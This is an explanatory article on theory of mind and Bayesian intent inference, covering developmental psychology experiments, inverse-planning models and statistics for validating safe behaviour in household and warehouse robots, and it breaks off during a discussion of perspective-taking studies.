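# Naive theory of mind and the inference of human intent as a basis for safe robot behaviour

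## What theory of mind is and why robots were given one

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. A driver who slows down because a man at the kerb is staring at his phone has assumed that the man wants to cross and doesn't know a car is coming. Over the past 25 years, roboticists have built formal versions of this capacity into machines that share space with people. They hoped that a robot able to work out what a person is trying to do would be more useful to that person and less likely to hurt them. Avoiding harm may require more accurate guesses than being useful does.

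### Goals, beliefs and a piece of chocolate

The term "theory of mind" dates from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) study of a single chimpanzee. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because attributing them can help predict what others will do. The chimpanzee, a fourteen-year-old named Sarah, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer paused each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes came on one problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks off a box before he could move it.

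Sarah might have managed this without thinking about the man's purposes, by completing a sequence she knew or choosing what she would have done herself. To test the second possibility, Premack and Woodruff filmed the same problems with two men, Sarah's favourite trainer and an acquaintance she showed no affection for, and offered photographs of mishaps alongside the solutions. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for the favourite and twice out of eight for the other man, so she was not simply putting herself in the actor's place. But it was now unclear whether she was predicting anything. She could have been choosing what the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see happen to him, and Premack and Woodruff conceded that their tests could not tell these apart. They also postponed the question of whether a chimpanzee's inferences about minds are accurate,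 which they considered too difficult for the time being. That was sensible for psychologists who wanted to know whether the capacity existed, but an engineer mainly needs to know whether the inferences are accurate.

Sarah's tests gave much more evidence about purposes than about beliefs. A belief is easiest to detect when it is wrong, because as long as people's beliefs match the world, an observer can predict what they will do from their goals and the world alone. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built their 1983 test for children around a false belief. In the version that PsyBlog retells, a boy called Maxi sees his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, she uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The children are asked which cupboard Maxi will look in when he comes back hungry.

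The answer is the blue one, because that is where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Maxi has a false belief, and a child can only answer correctly by keeping that belief separate from what the child knows. The original abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives the results for two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting does not explain the failures, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten where the object first was in only about a fifth of their errors.

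Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories so that the character wanted either to tell a friend truthfully where the object was or to mislead a rival. Of the children who had understood the false belief, 85% also correctly predicted that he would send the friend to where the object no longer was and the rival to where it really was. His advice to the friend was unhelpful, despite his good intention, because his belief was wrong. Someone who understood his intention but ignored his belief would have predicted the opposite.

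Researchers still dispute how early this understanding begins. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, accept that infants show some sensitivity to false beliefs in tasks that track their expectations as events unfold, years before they can pass the standard test at around four. Perner and Roessler attribute this sensitivity to unconscious knowledge of how people regularly behave, rather than to judgements about what someone thinks. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work after Sarah and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none at that date that they understand false beliefs. Understanding goals and understanding false beliefs appear to be separable skills, and the second is harder to acquire.

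### The naive theory of rational action

Infants do well at the goal-reading half, and *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) proposes an account of how. It describes an experiment in which infants watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly approach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then took the rectangle away. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a straight path, which it had never done before. Infants usually look longer at things they don't expect, and the familiar jump surprised them because there was no longer anything to jump over.

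On this account, an infant relates an action, an end state, and the constraints of the situation. The end state explains the action if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it within those constraints. Gergely and Csibra's later paper, *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), puts the assumption more simply: actions bring about goals by the most efficient means available. They called this the naive theory of rational action. "Naive" here means untaught, as in the naive physics that leads a toddler to expect a dropped cup to fall. Adults rely on the theory as much as infants do.

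None of this requires the infant to think about minds, because the obstacle, the action and the destination are all observable. Csibra and Gergely argued that beliefs and desires are added later, because the simpler scheme fails when somebody pretends or acts on a false belief. Maxi's walk to the blue cupboard is an absurd way to get chocolate from the green one, but it is efficient if the observer judges it against the world as Maxi believes it to be. They added that beliefs match reality most of the time, so the simpler reading is usually enough, and that part of growing up is learning when to switch to the more demanding one. A robot that reads only goals would have the same simplicity and would do well with people who know what is going on around them, but it would do badly with people who are mistaken. Somebody who is mistaken about where the robot is particularly needs it to be cautious.

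Even when a person's beliefs are true, their action can fit several goals. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) give the example of a friend in a kitchen pouring water from a bottle into a cup. She may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water, or have a drink, and perhaps nothing in the pouring itself shows which. Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem, because the observer has to infer a cause from an effect that many causes could produce. Recovering a solid scene from a flat image is also an inverse problem, and vision solves it by relying on assumptions, such as that light comes from above, which is wrong when the lamp is on the floor. Inferring goals relies on a similar assumption, that people act efficiently. They think this holds fairly well, since living things tend to save energy, but it leads the observer to infer the wrong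 goal when the person is not being efficient or when the observer does not know the person's constraints.

### How the idea reached robotics

Brian Scassellati, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's artificial intelligence laboratory, proposed giving a robot these abilities in the order in which children acquire them. In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, he argued that a robot meant to interact naturally with people must know about animate agents as well as objects, and he based his designs on Alan Leslie's and Simon Baron-Cohen's theories of child development. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, dates the influential version of this work to 2002 and reports that the field generally regards it as the first systematic attempt of its kind. The work was aimed at natural interaction, and safety came into the argument later.

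Yang, Bellingham and colleagues (2018) included social robotics among ten grand challenges for robotics. Jung counts theory of mind for robots as part of that list, but he thinks robots should work out what behaviour means by taking part in an interaction and spend less effort on inferring hidden states.

*Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2019) reviewed the early robot systems. Some had passed versions of the false-belief test by computing what a person could see from where they stood. One used this to tell a human partner about something the partner had missed, but its designers had hand-coded the places where an unseen object might be, so it did much less than a child does. A neural network had also predicted the behaviour of agents with false beliefs, on the assumption that the observer had access to everyone's states and actions, which a robot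 in a real room does not have. Bianco and Ognibene still expected theory of mind to let robots prepare for what people were about to do and look for the cues that would explain it. They were less sure that the efficiency principle would make this possible, because the person being observed may not care about efficiency.

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanoid Factors*, a set of design principles for human-shaped robots. They say such robots need to estimate people's knowledge, goals, emotions, stress, workload and beliefs from evidence such as gaze, posture and speech, and that these estimates should be well calibrated as well as accurate. A robot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 90% confident that a person will reach for a cup, the person should do so about nine times in ten. A robot can slow down or ask when its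 confidence is low, but this protects people only if its confidence is low when its estimates are likely to be wrong. This is a requirement for designers and does not show that any robot meets it.

### Wants, rules and the way from one to the other

Roboticists needed numbers to put the naive theory into a computer. For a woman making coffee before work, the reward function describes what she wants by giving a score to each state or action. Fresh coffee might be worth 10 points to her and instant coffee 6, with 1 point subtracted for every minute of waiting. Her policy is the rule for what she does in each situation, such as filling the kettle if it is empty or using bottled water if the tap is off. The planner is the process, whether careful calculation or habit, that turns her reward function into her policy.

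Fresh coffee takes six minutes and instant takes one. The totals are therefore 4 points for fresh and 5 for instant, so an efficient planner would have her drink instant. Suppose she makes fresh coffee anyway, because she always has. A robot that knows her other scores and assumes she is efficient will infer that fresh coffee is worth at least 11 points to her, because at any lower value instant would have the higher total. The robot's arithmetic is right, but its conclusion is wrong because it has attributed her choice to her wants, when it was due to her planner.

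Beliefs complicate matters further. In a similar scene from Csibra and Gergely's 2007 paper, an observer expects someone to make instant coffee but sees her reach for a box of tea bags. She may be making tea after all, or she may think the box has coffee in it, in which case a helpful observer would tell her. Her arm moves the same way in both cases. Intent inference means using observed behaviour to estimate what a person is trying to do. It has to work back from that movement through a planner and beliefs that the robot cannot see either.

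### Physical and semantic safety

A robot can avoid many accidents without a theory of mind. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that safety in robotics has traditionally meant physical safety, which is keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a defined set of dangerous physical states, such as collisions, falls or excessive force. Because engineers can specify that set, they have developed mathematical methods that give strong assurances that the robot will stay outside it. An arm that halts whenever anything comes within half a metre doesn't need to infer what the person beside it wants. Some prediction is needed once people move, since a collision depends on where they will be a second later, but a designer can often allow for every position they could reach in that time.

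Sinha and colleagues consider generalist robots, which take open-ended instructions in ordinary language and might cook, clean and do repairs in the same house. Their taxonomy sorts the risks into hazards that depend on context, misalignment (behaviour that violates people's values even when the user means well), and deliberate misuse or attack. Under contextual hazards, they discuss both physical safety and semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things mean in context. Their examples of semantic hazards are a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, gives a whole blueberry to a baby of about a year, or drapes a blanket over a space heater. In each case the robot could move flawlessly, without a collision or excessive force. They place physical and semantic hazards on a spectrum, with semantic hazards depending more heavily on context and tending to take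 longer to cause injury.

Intent is harder to ignore at the semantic end because the harm often depends on what a person does next. A blueberry in a bowl is dangerous if the adult who asked for it is about to feed it to a baby, but harmless if the adult plans to eat it. Keeping a safe distance does not help, because the robot's task is to hand the food over. Instructions also leave out a lot. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" and assumes it will not mix bleach with ammonia.

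Only part of semantic safety, though, requires inferring what people think. An allergy is a physical fact that a robot could look up in a record. A rule against mixing bleach and ammonia protects everyone, whatever they intended when they asked for a clean kitchen. Knowledge of the world covers these cases, and using intent inference for them makes the problem harder than necessary. A robot needs to infer mental states when the same action is safe or dangerous depending on what somebody is trying to do or believes to be true.

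### When safety rests on the inference

Suppose a heavy household robot has to cross a kitchen while a man stands at the counter with his back to the robot. Its software predicts that he is about to walk to the fridge on his left. One designer uses the prediction to choose a route around his other side, and separately makes the robot keep its distance and stop if he comes near, so the robot arrives late if the prediction is wrong. Another designer relies on the same prediction to let the robot pass close behind him at full speed, so it knocks him down if the prediction is wrong.

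Both robots infer intent, which makes them faster when things go well. Only the second design relies on the inference for safety, so that robot is safe only if the inference is right. Even if the robot correctly estimates the man's goal, he could still get hurt. He might want to reach the fridge, wrongly think the floor behind him is clear, and step back to turn round. The questions to settle are whether anyone can infer goals and beliefs from behaviour reliably enough to justify the second design, and what should protect the man if they cannot.

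## Decide what will depend on the inference and how reliable it must be

The robot crossing the kitchen could use inference about the man at the counter to predict where he will step, to work out what he wants it to do, or to notice that he is wrong about something that is about to hurt him. A designer should decide which of these uses the robot will depend on before choosing a model of the man, because the harm from a mistake and the robot's options for recovering from it differ in each case.

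### What goes wrong, and what the robot can do instead

A wrong prediction of movement can end in a collision, but the robot has a good fallback because it can slow down, stop or go round. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) describes warehouse robots that do one of these whenever somebody enters their path. They do so even if the person has seen them and would happily share the aisle, which wastes time but hurts nobody.

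A robot's predictions of movement may be least accurate for the people who most need them to be right. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) points out that earlier models leave out whether a person knows the robot is there, recognises the danger and is willing to act on it. A man who has noticed the robot will probably wait for it to pass, but if he hasn't, he may step back into it, and a prediction that he will make room will be wrong. *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a robot that ignores what people can see may attribute their behaviour to the wrong intention.

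When a robot misreads what somebody wants, it does the wrong thing, and the harm depends on the task. Cheng, Hindriks and Belopolsky (2026), in *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras*, used a robot's ordinary camera to detect when people looked up from a tablet to the robot's face, which they tend to do when they have finished a task. The method detected completion with 77.6% accuracy. That is tolerable if a mistake only makes a screen change too soon, but not if the robot hands out medicine. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movement, warns that homes combine ambiguous instructions with users who are not experts and may be vulnerable.

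If the inference isn't reliable enough, the robot can ask the user. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) proposes that a robot and its user resolve disagreements about the state of the world through explanation and joint recovery. Asking works as long as the robot can safely wait for an answer.

When a person holds a dangerous false belief, waiting may be a mistake. If a woman is about to trip over a ball she hasn't seen, a robot that stops when it is unsure will stand still while she falls. She is no worse off than if she had no robot, unless she has come to rely on it and stopped watching the floor. But if the robot raises a false alarm, it may startle her or get in her way.

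The best fallback here is for the robot to deal with the hazard without deciding what anyone believes, by picking up the ball or warning everybody about it. But to do this, the robot has to recognise hazards. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) tested AI models on 1,000 inspection tasks in simulated homes and scored them on F1, which combines precision (how many of the reported hazards were real) with recall (how many of the real hazards the model reported). The best off-the-shelf model scored about 34.7%, against 98.0% for a human inspector. Precision was far higher than recall, so the models' errors were mostly missed hazards.

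### A robot that steps in before someone trips

Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, built a robot to spot this kind of false belief. The robot, Shadow, has a camera and a laser scanner but no loudspeaker, and its only available action is to drive to an object it can see. In the test room, a person is about to walk to a couch and a ball is in the way.

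The software lists the objects in the person's field of view and treats each one as a possible destination. For each destination, it uses the robot's own route planner to plan a route on a map that contains only what the person can see. It then moves a simulated person along that route through the full scene, including the ball, and marks the intention as dangerous if there is a collision. The same reasoning solves the puzzle of Maxi and the chocolate.

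Zapata and colleagues assume that the robot cannot tell how far down the person is looking, so the software tries a range of gaze angles and raises the alarm if any of them leads to a collision. This establishes only that someone in that position could fail to notice the ball, which is much easier to get right than whether the person has actually failed to notice it.

A second program simulates the robot driving to each object in view, reruns the person's walk with the robot in its new place, and selects a move that prevents the collision. This relies on the robot being bigger than the ball, so that the person sees the robot and walks round it.

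Zapata and colleagues ran the simulation 180 times, varying the positions of the robot, the ball and the person. They discarded 13 runs in which the robot detected no intention. In the other 167, it judged the danger correctly 79.64% of the time, and every error was a false alarm. They attribute these errors mainly to inaccurate shapes in the simulator and noisy distance measurements. Their percentages imply about 34 false alarms and 54 runs with a real danger, all of which the robot detected. It found a move that would prevent the collision in about 46 of those 54 runs, typically within a second. In the other eight or so, it predicted the collision but found no move that would prevent it.

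I would not lean on the perfect detection record, because of the 13 discarded runs.

A robot that detects no intention gives no warning, so the robot missed a danger in any discarded run where the person was heading for the ball. If that was true of all 13 discarded runs, it missed 13 of 67 dangers, or about a fifth.

Zapata and colleagues then ran trials with people. Six volunteers steered the simulated person with a joystick, using a view that hid the ball, and all six avoided the ball once the robot came into sight. Five others crossed a real room while reading a sheet of paper, with a backpack on the floor in place of the ball. Nobody had told them about the robot. The robot reached the backpack in time in all five trials, and the walkers went round, some of them rather surprised.

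This early result is encouraging, but it leaves the robot's ability to guess intentions largely untested. The experimenters told the volunteers where to go, and Zapata and colleagues state that they assumed people always take the risky path. The room held one person and one obstacle. They acknowledge that with two people in danger, the robot would have to choose between them. They also did not compare Shadow with a robot that parks beside anything on the floor that someone might trip over, which it could do without a theory of mind.

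### What has followed

There seems to be little direct follow-up to the paper by Zapata and colleagues. The University of Extremadura, where the group works, lists two citations for the journal version. Other groups have worked on parts of the problem, mostly in simulation.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two maps of a house, one of where things are and one of where a person thinks they are. The robot updates the second map with whatever the person would have seen between the robot's sightings of them. They tested it in a simulated house where most objects had moved while the occupant was out. The robot's estimate of the occupant's beliefs was off by about 0.36 metres per object on average, partly because of flaws in the simulator. That error hardly matters when the robot is helping someone find a saucepan,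 but it could matter when someone is about to tread on a toy. The simulated occupant also noticed everything in view, which real people do not. Kolb and colleagues leave one use of the method, warning workers about hazards they haven't seen, to future work.

Haug and colleagues want to make robots less cautious by having them slow down only for workers who haven't noticed them. Their software estimates which way a worker's head is facing and gives an awareness score from 0, when the robot is outside a cone in front of the face, to 1, when it is in the centre. They demonstrated this on one 25-second simulated encounter. The score matched the view from the worker's eyes at the three moments they examined, but a worker can face a robot without noticing it. If a robot kept its speed up because of a high score, the worker's safety would depend on the inference that the worker had noticed it.

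Shadow's remedy depends on the person seeing the robot, which does not always help. Fu and colleagues had 12 people play two computer games with a restricted field of view. In a shared kitchen, participants completed an average of 11.75 subtasks when the robot kept itself in view and 3.17 when its behaviour did not account for what they could see. Part of this gap comes from the game's rules, which let players look for an item only after seeing the robot carry it. In a driving game, sessions averaged 1.42 collisions when cars moved into the driver's view, 1.25 when they did not account for it and 1.17 when they stayed out of it. Those differences are small for a sample of 12, but a robot that suddenly appears in front of a man carrying a hot pan could plausibly cause the accident that its appearance was meant to prevent.

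### How sure the robot has to be

Suppose the robot must decide whether to pass close behind the man at the counter. Stopping costs an amount S and always prevents contact. Contact costs C, and p is the probability of contact if the robot proceeds. Proceeding then costs p × C on average, so it is justified only if p × C is less than S, which means

p < S / C.

If contact is 10,000 times as bad as stopping, the robot should keep moving only when the probability of contact is below 1 in 10,000. A robot that estimates a 99.9% probability that a person will stay clear should still stop, because the remaining 0.1% is ten times that limit.

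No experiment can determine how bad each error is, but a designer can check whether the chosen values are sensible. A ratio of 10,000 means that one contact is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. That is probably too cautious for a light plastic robot that might brush someone's sleeve, but it may not be cautious enough for a machine that could break a hip. Raising the ratio to a million lowers the threshold to 1 in a million.

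The threshold applies to each decision, and robots make many of them. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. Many of those might be harmless. But even a robot that met the much stricter limit, proceeding 10,000 times a day with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contact each time, would hit someone about once a day. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has given contact too little weight in setting the limit.

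For a dangerous false belief, the same reasoning favours acting on weak evidence. Standing still does not prevent the harm here, so the robot should step in if the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the severity of the harm, exceeds the disruption caused by interfering. If the harm is rated 10,000 and the disruption 1, the robot should step in even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the woman will trip, provided that stepping in would prevent the trip and create no new danger. With those ratings, Shadow's 34 false alarms matter little, and Zapata and colleagues say that recall is more important than precision for their robot.

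Kolb and colleagues' robot told people about objects that had moved. They prioritised precision because they expect people to prefer fewer suggestions to wrong ones. The method they favoured was right in 77% of its suggestions but found only 41% of the objects worth mentioning. That trade-off is reasonable for saucepans, but a team that reused the same settings to warn people about hazards would miss most of the hazards.

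### How many trials it takes to show it

Suppose a robot fails with probability r in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical studies, sets this equal to 0.05 to find the highest failure rate consistent with n failure-free trials at 95% confidence. This gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

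Robot studies are usually much smaller than that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the upper limit on the failure rate as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. By the same formula, Shadow's 54 detected dangers are compatible with a miss rate of about 5%, even leaving out the discarded runs. Its five successes with real walkers are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

A single failure, in this case one contact, raises the number of trials needed from about 30,000 to about 47,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control software in simulation, finds that 45 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but that the number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%.

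The trials also have to be independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be, because they often share a setup or an operator. Thirty thousand passes behind the same man in the same kitchen would provide little evidence about passes behind his neighbour. The bound applies only to the conditions tested. At one pass a minute, 30,000 passes would take 500 hours, which is feasible for a company, but nobody should run them at full speed behind people who might get hurt. Simulation avoids the injuries, but its results depend on how realistic the simulated people are, and their behaviour comes from the kind of model that the trials are supposed to check.

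### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose the man steps back suddenly in 1 pass out of 1,000. Software that always predicts he will stay where he is would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every movement that could injure him.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in tests of AI models. An earlier benchmark, *MindPower* (2025), had models watch a complete video before deciding how to help somebody with a false belief or an unstated goal. *MindHelper* put the models in charge of a robot in a simulated home, where they had to step in at the right moment and otherwise leave people alone. One model, OneThinker, never stepped in, so it scored 0% on the episodes that called for help and 100% on those that did not, an average of 50%. The paper's own system, which keeps a separate record of what each person believes, averaged 67.81%. It scored 99.90%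 for staying out of the way and 35.71% for stepping in when somebody needed help.

The cost threshold requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the passes the robot rates at 1 in 10,000, about that share should end in contact. Checking calibration only across all passes together can mislead the designer. Suppose the robot assigns 1 in 10,000 to every pass. In 99 passes out of 100, the man is busy at the counter and never steps back. In the remaining one, he has just dropped a spoon, and the chance of contact is 1 in 100. The average chance is 1 in 10,000, so the robot is calibrated overall, but it understates the danger a hundredfold whenever he drops a spoon.

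The designer therefore has to check calibration separately in situations where unusual behaviour is likely, identified by signs the robot can detect beforehand, such as a dropped spoon or a child running in. Each situation needs its own trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of a robot's 30,000 failure-free trials involved people with walking frames, the upper limit on its failure rate with those people is 1%.

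Designers can reduce the number of trials by making less depend on the inference, but the overall failure rate can then hide a high risk to a few people. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone takes about three billion clean runs, and considers proving most cases safe so that only the rest need testing. Suppose a distance rule that ignores intent made contact impossible in 99% of passes. The inference could then fail in 1 in 100 of the remaining passes without pushing the overall rate above 1 in 10,000, and about 300 clean trials from those passes would be enough to show that it fails no more often than that. But the people in those passes would face a hundred times the acceptable risk. It would be better for the robot to stop for them, which would mean one stop in every hundred passes.

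## Model the person and infer goals and beliefs

To estimate how likely somebody is to step into its path, a robot needs a model of how people choose what to do. A common model expresses the naive theory of rational action mathematically. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed it in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) as an account of how people understand each other, and called it inverse planning because the observer works back from an action to its goal.

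### From footsteps to a destination

Suppose a woman is walking along a corridor with door A near one end and door B near the other. The designer first lists the woman's possible goals, A and B, and gives each a starting probability, or prior. With no other information, each prior is one half.

The designer then gives every action a value under every goal. A step towards A is worth 1 to somebody who wants to reach A and 0 to somebody who wants to reach B, and these values are swapped for a step towards B. In a building with more turnings, a route planner could calculate the values from the distance left to walk.

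A perfectly efficient person would always take the better step, but real people dither. Designers allow for this with the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person picks better actions more often but not every time:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a, g) is the value of that action to that person, and exp is the exponential function. The sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0, a person who wants door A steps either way at random. The same person steps towards door A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2.

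Bayes' rule turns these probabilities round, from how likely the steps are given a goal to how likely the goal is given the steps:

P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₀, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T₋₁, g)

P(g) is the prior, a₁ to a_T are the T actions the robot has seen, and s₀ to s_T₋₁ are the situations in which she took them. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the robot scales the results to add up to 1 across the goals. In the corridor, each step towards A multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β). Starting from even odds, three steps therefore raise the odds to e³ at β = 1, or about 20 to 1, which is a 95% probability of A. At β = 2, they raise the odds to e⁶, or about 403 to 1, which is a 99.8% probability.

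The woman has done the same thing in both cases. If the robot may act only when it is 99.99% sure of her goal, it needs ten steps at β = 1 and five at β = 2, so a designer who doubles β halves the evidence the robot requires. The prior also matters, because if only one person in 20 uses door A, three steps towards it at β = 1 bring the odds to roughly even. Designers can estimate β and the prior from records of how people behave in the building, and some let β vary to reflect how much to trust the model.

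Good estimates of β and the prior do not help if the list of goals is incomplete. Suppose the designer left out a third door, C, beyond A. Somebody walking to C takes the same three steps, so the robot again gives A a probability of 95% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 2, this time wrongly. That probability rises with every step until she walks past A. If the robot planned to cross the corridor just beyond A, expecting her to have gone in, it would drive into her path. If the list had included C with the same prior as the other doors, the robot would have given A and C about 49% each at β = 1 and had a reason to wait.

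The formula also treats each step as a fresh choice, which suits random slips but not lasting mistakes. Somebody who has misread a sign keeps walking the wrong way until she notices. Suppose 2% of the people in this corridor do that. Of those who want A, 98% walk towards it, and so do 2% of those who want B. The odds that somebody walking towards A wants A can never exceed 49 to 1, however long the robot watches. At β = 2, the robot's estimate would exceed that limit on the second step.

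### When the person may be mistaken

A designer can handle the misread sign by adding beliefs to the model. Suppose tea is behind door A and coffee is behind door B. The woman wants one of them, and she may have the doors the wrong way round. This gives four possibilities, since either wish can go with either belief.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a simple procedure for this kind of calculation. The program lists every combination of goal and starting state of the world, weights each by its prior probability, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each new action given that combination. The paper assumes that the observed person knows the true state of the world, so its model can't represent someone who is mistaken about it. A robot meant to catch dangerous mistakes would also have to list possible false beliefs and judge each action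 by what the person believes about the world.

Suppose tea and coffee are equally popular and 90% of people know which door is which. After three steps towards A at β = 1, there is about an 86% chance that the woman wants tea and knows where it is, and about a 10% chance that she wants coffee and is going to the wrong room. With more steps, these figures level off at 90% and 10%, where the 10% is the share of people the designer assumed to be mistaken. As with the reach for the tea bags, the movement is the same either way, so the robot needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

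One such kind of evidence is what the person has been able to see. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) builds this into a model and compares the results with human judgements. In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

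People who watched an animation of this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, even though that truck never appears. To infer this, they had to know that a Mexican truck existed, just as the robot in the corridor needed its list of doors.

For a single action, the model's formula is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

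A is the student's action, D is his desires, S is the situation and P is his percepts (what he sees). B₀ is his belief before he looks, B₁ is his belief afterwards, and B is the two together. The last factor is the prior. Pr(P | S) is the probability of seeing something from where he stands, Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how a rational person would revise a belief after seeing it, and Pr(A | B₁, D) is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with a small penalty for every step. The full version repeats this along the whole path.

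The student in this model has a 360-degree field of view, so he sees everything around him except what walls hide. This assumption is harmless in a cartoon seen from above, but in the kitchen it would lead the robot to infer that a man facing the counter had seen it behind him.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched such animations and rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he had believed was in the far spot. In the second, participants could not see the three food carts and had to work out where they were from how somebody searched for them. Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. In TrueBelief, the student knew where everything was. NoCost ignored the effort of walking. MotionHeuristic used only movement towards or away from each spot, with weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and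 the average human judgement, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, and it needed beliefs, percepts and effort together to do so, but MotionHeuristic predicted the belief ratings about as well. The full model's 0.91 for desires came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of story, such as going straight to the near truck or looking round the corner and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings, though those ratings hardly varied.

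Baker and colleagues chose β to fit the participants' judgements. In the first experiment, the best value was 2.5 for the full model and 9.0 for TrueBelief, although both models were fitted to the same judgements of the same animations. A value of β fitted with one model therefore can't be treated as a fact about people and reused in another.

### Matching the observer and matching the person

The student in the animation was a triangle following a path the experimenters had drawn. It had no real desire for lunch, so nobody could check whether the participants' inferences about it were correct. The correlations measure how closely the model agrees with human observers. Csibra's (2017) commentary on the paper, *Cognitive science*, likewise describes the achievement as predicting the inferences people make about the mental states behind others' actions.

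That is good evidence about how people explain behaviour, but not that their explanations are correct. If observers and the model both overestimate how efficiently people pursue their goals, their predictions will match but be wrong. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the first experiment's analysis because the movements did not fit a rational agent. This was reasonable for a study of how observers interpret rational action, but a robot cannot exclude people who behave oddly.

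People get through crowded stations by guessing where others are going, and a designer could argue from this that the everyday theory is roughly accurate. I find the argument fairly persuasive for walking. But people in a station also watch, dodge, hesitate and apologise, so they may avoid collisions even when their first guesses are poor.

Psychologists who have measured the accuracy of these inferences have found mixed results. Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2003) tested whether adults use what they know about another person's view. Two people sat on opposite sides of a grid of cells, some of which were closed off on one side. One person, the "director", could not see into the closed cells and asked the other to move objects. The listeners often failed to allow for what the director could not see, even though they understood that those cells were closed to her.

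Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that this game reliably tests whether people use theory of mind in communication. One objection is that the game's artificial demands produce the errors, and they may well produce some. However, adults in a later version made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than an arbitrary rule, which suggests that taking the speaker's perspective was itself part of the difficulty.

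*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand others better when told to take their perspective. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, spotted lies, and predicted what their spouses would like. In a separate survey of 336 people, about 68% expected the instruction to improve accuracy. In the experiments, the instruction produced no consistent improvement and, if anything, made people slightly less accurate overall, while occasionally making them more confident. In the final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy.

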